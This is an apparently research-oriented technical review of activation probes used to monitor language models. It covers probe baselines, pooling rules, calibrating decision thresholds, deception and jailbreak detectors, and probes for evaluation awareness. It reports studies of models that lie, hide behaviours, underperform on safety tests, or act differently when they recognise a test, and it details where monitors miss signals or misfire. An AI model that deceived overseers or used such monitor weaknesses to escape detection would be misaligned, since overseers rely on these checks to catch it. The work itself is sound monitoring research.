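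A control should also preserve the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

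A network with random weights is another baseline, and it shows how much the form of the probe can matter. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) compared BERT with an untrained copy on 17 datasets. These are approximate accuracies for one of them, a part-of-speech dataset. The figures for the full test set are calculated from the reported drops after filtering.

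| Probe and test data | BERT | Untrained copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full test set | 97% | 66% | 31 points |
| Multilayer, full test set | 97% | 83% | 14 points |
| Linear, filtered | 83% | 25% | 59 points |
| Multilayer, filtered | 84% | 49% | 35 points |

Switching to a multilayer probe halved BERT's apparent advantage without changing BERT's own score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra filtered out the roughly 97% of test words that had appeared in training with only one tag. They conclude that biased test data explain much of the untrained network's success and that simple probes work without those data. Filtering does not work for every task. On one filtered dataset for predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, a linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the untrained copy.

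### Information or ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) opposed all such restrictions on probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, they see no difference between learning a task and identifying linguistic structure. The mathematics behind this position is short. The information that an activation *h* gives about a label *y* is

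*I*(*h*; *y*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*y*) − *L*

where *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, *H*(*y* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation, and *L* is the probe's expected loss on new data, all in bits. With balanced classes *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.4 shows that the activation contains at least 0.6 bits, and a multilayer probe with a loss of 0.1 shows that it contains at least 0.9. The better probe gives the tighter bound, so anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the best one available.

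Defenders of restricted probes can reply that an unrestricted probe's success shows very little about the model. Activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text itself, so a powerful enough probe could do as well by reading the text. People who ask what a model has worked out usually want to know how easily a simple probe could extract it. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly agree. They hold that restricted probes can show how easily a task can be learned from the activations, but not that the activations encode the structure itself.

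Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message describes the probe and then supplies whatever the probe's predictions leave uncertain:

description length = cost of describing the probe + Σ −log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*)

Without a probe, encoding 1,000 balanced labels takes 1,000 bits. A simple probe that takes 50 bits to describe and has an average loss of 0.2 bits per label reduces the total to 250. An elaborate probe that takes 700 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.1 reduces it only to 800, so the simple probe scores better despite its higher loss. Voita and Titov argue that their measure, unlike selectivity, does not require tuning the probe. They demonstrate this on a multilayer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have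 low selectivity at its default settings.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that measuring description length adds much on large datasets. By a standard approximation, describing a simple probe with *P* weights and *n* training examples takes about (*P*/2) log₂ *n* bits. This number is the same for a trained network and an untrained one, so only the probe's fit can differ. Their argument does not transfer to small deception datasets, because the approximation is valid only when examples far outnumber weights. With 8,192 weights and 1,000 labels, it gives about 41,000 bits for a probe that can save at most 1,000 bits in encoding the labels. In such cases, researchers have to compute the description length in a different way.

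Selectivity is also an imperfect measure of a probe, because accuracy on the control task depends partly on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model was 74.48% accurate on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly also make the tags easier to look up.

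Very restricted probes can rank layers in the wrong order. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, using either BERT's layer 0, which represents words without context, or its layer 6. Layer 0 did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 did better with more. They suggest that a probe with little data first learns simple cues, such as the word "the", which are clearest in layer 0.

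The length of the vectors also mattered. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled ELMo's context-free word vectors by joining each to a copy of itself, which added no information. With up to about 2,000 examples, the doubled vectors outperformed ELMo's first contextual layer. With all the data, they reached 72.91%, hardly more than the original vectors' 72.73% and far below the contextual layer's 85.74%. A single score from a small probe on little data can therefore mislead. Plotting scores across several probe sizes and sample sizes would show that the ranking reverses.

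### How pooling can hide or invent a signal

Let *sⱼ* = *w*·*hⱼ* be the score of token *j* in a text of *n* tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares these rules, among others:

- Mean: (1/*n*) Σⱼ *sⱼ*
- Maximum: maxⱼ *sⱼ*
- Last token: *sₙ*
- Softmax: Σⱼ e^(*sⱼ*/*φ*) *sⱼ* / Σⱼ e^(*sⱼ*/*φ*)
- Attention: Σⱼ e^(*q*·*hⱼ*) (*v*·*hⱼ*) / Σⱼ e^(*q*·*hⱼ*)

Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and a lower temperature *φ* strengthens the effect. Attention pooling uses one learned direction, *q*, for the weights and another, *v*, for the scores. The study also tests a rolling rule, which averages the scores in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

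Suppose a probe scores each token in a text and flags the text as harmful if the combined score is above 0. In a harmful text of 1,000 tokens, five adjacent tokens score 10 and the rest score −1. The mean is (50 − 995)/1,000 = −0.945, so a probe that uses the mean misses the text, while one that uses the maximum, 10, catches it. In a harmless text of the same length, one token scores 10 and the rest score −1. The mean is correctly negative, at −0.989, but the maximum is again 10 and causes a false alarm.

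| Pooling rule | Harmful, 5 of 1,000 tokens score 10 | Harmful, 5 of 1,000,000 tokens score 10 | Harmless, 1 of 1,000 tokens scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.945 | −1.000 | −0.989 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Last token, if it scores −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Softmax, *φ* = 1 | 9.96 | 1.53 | 9.82 |
| Softmax, *φ* = 5 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Highest mean of 40 consecutive tokens | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.725 |

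Only the rolling rule gets all three texts right, and it does so because the five telling tokens are adjacent. If they were more than 40 tokens apart, it would give the harmful texts −0.725 as well.

Softmax can fail on long inputs even though it favours high scores. At *φ* = 1, each ordinary token has a tiny weight, but a million of them together outweigh the five informative ones. Attention pooling has the same weakness because its denominator contains the same kind of sum.

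The maximum token score has the opposite problem with length, since longer texts are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stray high score, a 1,000-token text triggers a false alarm 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token text does so 99.99% of the time.

### Two comparisons with different winners

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained six probe forms, three times each, on synthetic conversations at layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B. It tested them on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and tool use, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed little. The maximum and rolling rules nearly matched these three on one medical dataset, perhaps because particular words mattered more there. The last-token probe did consistently poorly. The researchers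 chose the layer using an early probe design, so another layer might have suited some of the six forms better.

The ranking also depended on sample size. Mean pooling was strongest with little training data, and attention and softmax overtook it only with more. This makes sense for attention, which has twice as many weights to learn. The researchers chose attention for their further experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax scored slightly higher on the test data. Despite its good average AUROC, the probe was not a good detector on its own, catching only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

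Handwritten examples showed both kinds of failure even with attention pooling. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". In another example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention weights were larger on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

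In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. The long test prompts combined code repositories with either a harmful request, buried in the code, or a harmless one. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

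They trained each form from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. All the forms below except the linear probe pass each activation through a shared multilayer network before pooling. MultiMax finds the highest token score for each of several scoring directions, called heads, and adds these scores together. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average.

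| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

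The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the pooling rule, since both probes were trained with attention and differ in how they pool at test time. Changing the rule turned a probe that missed most long attacks into one that missed none but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. Comparing the linear probe with the others is less informative because it also lacks their multilayer network.

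In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the attention probe raises no false alarms on long inputs and misses seven in eight long attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs. The probe's weighted error is still only 3.53%, because that measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The form of the probe affected test error more than its random starting point did. Choosing the best of 100 starts instead of a median one lowered the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. The difference between the best form and the mean-pooled linear probe was 3.9 points.

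The two studies are compatible. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, so averaging works. But a single harmful request can make a million-token prompt an attack, and averaging dilutes the signal from that request. The last row of the table also shows that attention pooling could handle long prompts once it had trained on some, so its earlier failure was due to poor generalisation rather than limited capacity.

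### Is deception one direction?

Kumar used probes of different forms to test four hypotheses about how Gemma 3 models represent deception. The models might represent it along one direction, or in a subspace where different kinds of deception use different directions. They might represent it in a cone, where a direction signals deception but its opposite does not. Or the probes might detect only entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word.

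Kumar reports decisive evidence against the single-direction hypothesis. The test uses principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.609 to 0.804 on the first component alone, 0.908 to 0.990 on the first five, and at least 0.994 on 50.

However, the ordinary logistic probe in the same study also uses one direction, and it scored at least 0.998. A probe on *k* components computes

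Σᵢ *cᵢ*(*uᵢ*·*h*) = (Σᵢ *cᵢuᵢ*)·*h*

where *uᵢ* is the *i*-th component and *cᵢ* its weight. The sum in brackets is a single vector, so the probe on 50 components is a one-direction probe too. The low scores at *k* = 1 show that the direction of greatest variation is not the best one for separating the classes. They do not show that separating them takes more than one direction.

Transfer between datasets is a better test. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on replies that contradicted the model's estimated belief, so its direction does not work as a universal deception detector. But 0.147 is far below chance, and reversing the sign would give 0.853, so the direction does contain information about the second test dataset. A probe trained on all three datasets might still find a shared direction, since a probe trained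 on only one can also learn that dataset's peculiarities.

Kumar also checked whether the failures came from using the wrong layer. Retraining at the target dataset's best layer slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.602 to 0.574. It is unclear where the 0.602 comes from, because the six transfer scores it should summarise average only 0.418.

To test the subspace hypothesis, Kumar took the difference between the deceptive and the honest activation for each pair and measured the variance along the principal components of these differences. As a baseline, Kumar repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. No component's variance exceeded the baseline's 95th percentile in any dataset, and Kumar concludes that deception does not form a significant subspace.

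The real variance should hardly ever exceed this baseline, whether or not the analysis subtracts the average difference first. Suppose the differences along one direction are 3, 4, 5 and 4. They all point the same way, as a consistent deception signal would, with an average of 4 and a variance of 0.5. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth gives 3, −4, 5 and −4, with an average of 0 and a variance of 16.5. The real signal looks much weaker than the baseline because variance excludes the part that all the differences share. Without the subtraction, the flips change nothing, since a number and its negative have the same square. The eight ratios that Kumar reports for the first component are consistent with this, as they all lie between 0.798 and 1.000. Sign flips would make a sound baseline for the length of the average difference, which is 4 here and 0 after the flips.

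Kumar did not test the cone hypothesis, because the tests for a cone were run only if some component beat the baseline, and none did. The evidence against entropy is stronger. Entropy's correlation with the probe's score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value and changed sign between datasets, and removing entropy barely affected the AUROC.

Kumar's results on eight speaking styles raise a similar question about model size. Probes averaged 0.652, 0.759 and 0.609 on models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and 0.485 on the largest model, so they seemed to become fragile in the larger models. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data. Yet in the experiment with added styles, probes trained without those styles averaged 0.910 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.918 on the largest, so the gap between these two models closed without the extra data. The change of layer described earlier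 can explain the rise on the largest model, but Kumar mentions no such change for the 4-billion-parameter model.

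## Where the decision threshold is set

The decision threshold sets a probe's true and false positive rates in use. A probe can have a high AUROC but poor rates at the chosen threshold, as the high-stakes probe did.

### Why the usual measures disagree

Suppose two probes give negative examples normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of positive examples are also normal, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. At a threshold *t*,

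AUROC = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²))

detection = Φ((*μ* − *t*) / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and detection is the true positive rate. Call one probe narrow, with *σ* = 1 and *μ* = 2.33, and the other wide, with *σ* = 2 and *μ* = 3.68. Both have an AUROC of 0.95.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Detection, narrow probe | Detection, wide probe |
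|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% | 85% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | 0 | 99% | 97% |

AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The narrow probe's small lead at false positive rates above about 17% cancels the wide probe's large lead below that point. Rates under 1%, where a monitor may have to operate, make up only a hundredth of that range. A probe that detected nothing at false positive rates below 5% and everything at higher rates would also have an AUROC of 0.95.

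Accuracy at an output of 0.5 can favour the narrow probe, depending on which score each probe converts to 0.5. On balanced data, the narrow probe is 88% accurate if it outputs 0.5 at a score of 1.16, halfway between its class means. If the wide probe outputs 0.5 at a score of 3, it misses 37% of positives and is 82% accurate. With a threshold of 1.58, it would have been 90% accurate.

The ranking of real detectors can also change with the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) compared detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. On Llama 3 8B, a logistic probe had an average AUROC of 0.938 over twelve families of jailbreak, while MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, had 0.962. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, MTK also detected more jailbreaks, 74% compared with the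 probe's 68%. With a threshold meant to give 1%, the probe detected 42% and MTK 17%.

A classifier that ranks cases well can still score poorly if its built-in threshold is badly placed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested classifiers on cases that either followed or broke a regulation. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, had an AUROC of 0.908, slightly above the 0.901 of a general-purpose judge model. At their built-in thresholds, however, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.158 and the judge 0.831. When the researchers reset both thresholds using ten labelled pairs, the F1 scores were 0.804 and 0.817.

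The measures can also give the same ranking and differ only in the size of the gaps. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports this for probes transferred from one model to another. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, probes used on the model they were trained on had a detection rate of 82.0% at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 55.4% for transferred probes. AUROC gave the same ranking but showed smaller losses from transfer.

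### Why rare positives demand a low false positive rate

Most test sets contain many positives, whereas a monitor may see very few. Let *π* be the share of positives in the monitored data. Then

share of alarms that are right = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. Among 100,000 replies, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. On a balanced test set, the same two rates would make 99% of alarms right.

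Catching more deceptive replies would hardly help here. Even if the probe caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%. Overall accuracy would mislead a developer, because this probe is 99.0% accurate and a probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Eleven false alarms per real case may be tolerable if an alarm sends the reply to a check that uses more resources, but probably not if it blocks the reply.

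### What happens to a threshold on new data

A threshold is a fixed number, so it stops giving the intended error rates if new data shift the scores. For example, if longer conversations or a new system prompt raise every score from the narrow probe by 0.5 and the threshold stays at 2.33, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4% and detection rises from 50% to 69%. The AUROC stays at 0.95 because the order of the scores does not change.

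When positives are rare, the higher detection rate does little to offset the extra false alarms. With one positive in 1,000, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 4.8% to 2.0%. A shift of 0.5 in the other direction would lower the false positive rate to 0.24% and the detection rate to 31%. Operators might not notice the drop in detection, since they would only see fewer alarms.

To measure such shifts, Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, would raise an alarm. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts that real users had written, from the ToxicChat dataset. For comparison, they also set thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for the logistic probe, with detection averaged over the twelve jailbreak families.

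| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 77% | 40% |

With the Dolly threshold, the false positive rate was two and a half to four times the intended 5%. The ToxicChat threshold brought it close to 5% but lowered the detection rate by 20 to 36 percentage points. A paper that reported only the Dolly threshold's detection rates and the intended 5% would make the probe look much better than it was.

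Chance cannot explain most of the gap. A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat, but Tehabsim and colleagues put the plausible limit at about 9%. Part of the gap may be specific to this setup, because the probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, which could have led it to give Dolly prompts especially low scores. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a detector that used no training examples and scored only how improbable the text was also flagged 12% to 17% of the ToxicChat prompts.

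Some detection rates changed sharply with a small change in the threshold. On Llama 2 7B, MTK detected 11% of one jailbreak family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. If the scores had been normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, MTK's AUROC of 0.942 for that family would have meant 73% detection at the 5.4% rate. Most of the family's scores were evidently clustered just below the threshold for that rate.

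Sadhu and colleagues found that one probe direction could work for several datasets, but with a fixed threshold the false positive rate at their 95% detection target reached 77% to 94%. They therefore reuse the direction and set a new threshold for each domain.

### How many negatives a threshold needs

Even when calibration and test data are of the same kind, a small calibration set gives an unreliable threshold. With 100 negatives, a natural way to aim for 1% false positives is to raise an alarm for any score above the highest of the 100. On average, about 1% of new negatives will exceed that score. But a developer has only one calibration set, and the highest of 100 scores varies a lot from set to set. The chance that the resulting false positive rate is above *x* is

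(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰

This gives a 37% chance of a rate above 1%, a 13% chance of one above 2%, and a 5% chance of one above 3%. There is also a 5% chance that the rate is below about 0.05%, which would make the threshold far too strict. For the narrow probe, the middle 90% of calibration sets would give detection rates from 17% to 67%. Two researchers with the same probe could reach opposite conclusions about its usefulness only because they calibrated it on different negatives.

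Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states how many negatives a developer needs to be 95% confident that the false positive rate will not exceed a budget *α*:

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *α*)

The minimum number of negatives is 29 for a 10% budget, 59 for a 5% budget and, by the same formula, 299 for a 1% budget. The negatives must be independent, which repeated replies to one prompt are not. With only the minimum number, the threshold must be the highest calibration score, which is usually much stricter than the budget requires. A larger set allows a lower threshold with the same confidence.

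Gao applied this rule in four settings, using monitors that combined an activation probe with predictions made from the text. The high-stakes setting used data from the earlier study of high-stakes conversations.

| What the monitor predicts | Calibration negatives | AUROC | False positives / detection, 5% budget | False positives / detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
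| Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| An agent will follow instructions planted in a tool's output | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. The monitors fell short for different reasons, only some of which concern the probe.

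The high-stakes monitor detected 64% of positives at a false positive rate of 0.7%, well below the 5% limit. The calibration set had only 69 negatives, so the rule had to place the threshold at the highest calibration score. More calibration data would probably have allowed a less strict threshold. The monitor still detected more at this threshold than its AUROC of 0.957 would suggest. If scores were normally distributed with equal standard deviations for positives and negatives, that AUROC would give 48% detection at 0.7% false positives and 78% at 5%.

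The refusal monitor already had plenty of calibration negatives. It fell short of the required detection rate because the scores of the two classes overlapped too much, and Gao reports that shifting more data to calibration did not raise detection enough. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data, but results on the other 762 were similar, with an AUROC of 0.943 and 71% detection at the 5% budget.

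Training can target the low false positive range. Gao retrained the activation part of the refusal monitor this way for a 10% false positive budget. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing the probe by AUROC would therefore have selected the worse detector for that budget. However, Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version trained for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

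On the tool-using agent, the threshold meant to allow 10% false positives gave 20.0% with the combined monitor and 18.7% with the activation probe alone (14 false alarms in 75 cases). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms. The test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases, so more calibration cases of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

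That experiment also shows why researchers must define what counts as one false alarm. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted toward the false-alarm limit. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao therefore set the threshold using the highest score among the safe attempts in each case. A monitor that scores every reply in a long conversation needs its threshold set the same way if one alarm stops the conversation.

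The 23 negatives for the browser agent were too few for Gao's rule to set a threshold at either budget. Without a threshold, a monitor never raises an alarm, so reporting a false positive rate of zero for it would be meaningless.

### Which negatives to use

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. They trained one probe with the instruction-pair method and another on simple role-play. The probes separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When the researchers set the threshold to give 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, their probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

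The detection figures depend on which scores are used to set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found that the released code had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all pooled token scores, although the probe classifies each reply by its average token score. When they set the threshold on those averages instead, detection on the role-play test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

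Since the correction lowered detection, it must have raised the threshold, so the original threshold would have flagged more than 1% of the chat replies. Short replies could cause this. Suppose 98 replies have 300 tokens each, with token scores between −1 and 1 that average about 0, and two replies have ten tokens each, with token scores that average 5. The short replies supply fewer than 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores is below 1. A threshold set there flags both short replies, or 2% of all replies. Flagging no more than 1% would require a threshold of about 5.

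Correctly calibrating a threshold on ordinary chat doesn't show how many honest replies it would flag in the deception scenarios. Those replies may discuss insider trading or safety tests, which could raise their scores. Suppose chat scores average 0, honest replies in the scenarios average 1.5 and deceptive ones average 4.4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC for honest versus deceptive replies is then 0.98. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives on chat and detects 98% of deceptive replies, but it also flags 20% of honest replies in the scenarios. Reducing that 20% to 1% requires a threshold of 3.83, which lowers detection to 72%.

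These invented scores are consistent with the published ranges for both AUROC and detection rate. The right threshold depends on where the monitor will run. If one harmless reply in 100 comes from a scenario of this kind, the lower threshold gives an overall false positive rate of 1.2%, which is close to the target. If the monitor runs only on a trading assistant, that rate could be near 20%.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured a similar effect in probes for harmful requests. For each of five models, he trained a difference-of-means probe on harmful and harmless requests about different topics, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. He then applied the probes to 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic. The unmatched harmless prompts came from XSTest, a separate test set.

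| Measure, range over five models | Unmatched requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Detection | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| False positives | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The probes still flagged nearly all the harmful requests, but they flagged most of the legitimate ones too. They had evidently learned mostly the topic. Logistic and multilayer probes, along with a third nonlinear type, erred in the opposite direction, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the pairs but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

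Changing the threshold did not fully fix the difference-of-means probes. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Training new probes on matched pairs worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models he tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, although a classifier using only word counts also reached 0.955 when trained on the pairs.

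These probes are applied to requests rather than replies, so the effect may differ in size for deception probes. Deception probes do make the same kind of mistake. For example, the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

Cooney and colleagues also tested deception probes on thirteen models they trained to hide a particular behaviour. The positives were lies about that behaviour, and the negatives were honest answers to questions of the same form about behaviours the model did not have. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to guessing. A second probe, which read the activation where the model answered the question "did you lie?", had the same median AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

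If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. The first probe may therefore have had a usable signal and a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues could test this by resetting the threshold on some of the lies and honest answers and measuring balanced accuracy on the rest.

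## A worked case: do larger models represent being tested more strongly?

A language model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use, in which case its safety results would mean little. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness" and have tried to measure it with probes. Two studies used nearly the same method but reported different trends with model size. A third study examined how much such a trend depends on the experimenter's choices.

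### How the probes work

Both studies copied their probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with the options yes and no. They gave Llama 3.3 70B every question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer token. The probe's direction *d* is the mean activation for answers that affirm a test minus the mean for answers that deny it. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto *d* and averaged the results.

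Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances. Half the prompts were labelled as testing and half as deployment, meaning ordinary use. At layer 23 of 80, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

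The baselines support only a weaker conclusion. The researchers chose layer 23 for its score on these same prompts, but tested the random directions only at that layer. The two sets of filled-in answers also differ in whether they say yes or no, as well as in what they claim about testing, so part of *d* may simply separate agreement from denial.

### Two trends with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. They reported that this distance grows with model size as a power law.

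Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family, which they left out of the main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and they cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Even if those reports are right, leaving out a family that breaks the trend makes the trend look more general. They also tried three chat templates (the formatting placed around a conversation) on one model. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two, an early sign that prompt details mattered.

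*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The results below are ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Relative depth is the best layer's index divided by the model's total number of layers.

| Family and sizes | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer |
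|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 | 0.38, 0.43 |

Scores fell with size in Gemma 2 and followed no steady trend in Qwen 2.5. Manek does not report an overall correlation, but the 11 scores have a correlation of about −0.55 with the logarithm of model size. This weakens to about −0.20 without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma.

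Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had the highest probe score, but only 51% of its readable answers were correct, which is about chance. A high probe score therefore did not mean that the model could classify the prompts correctly when asked.

### Thirty-six framings around the same tasks

In a preprint, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how the result changes with the framing, the wording around a task that presents it as a test or as ordinary use. The main experiment had six steps:

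1. Write six evaluation framings and six deployment framings.
2. Combine each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gives 36 pairs.
3. Put the same task texts, identical to the byte, inside both framings of a pair.
4. At every layer, average the activations over the tokens of each prompt and subtract the deployment mean from the evaluation mean.
5. Score the 400 SAD prompts with the resulting direction and keep the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.
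6. Do this for four Qwen2.5 models and correlate their scores with the logarithm of their size.

The three pairs below share one evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. Only the deployment framing differs.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
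| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

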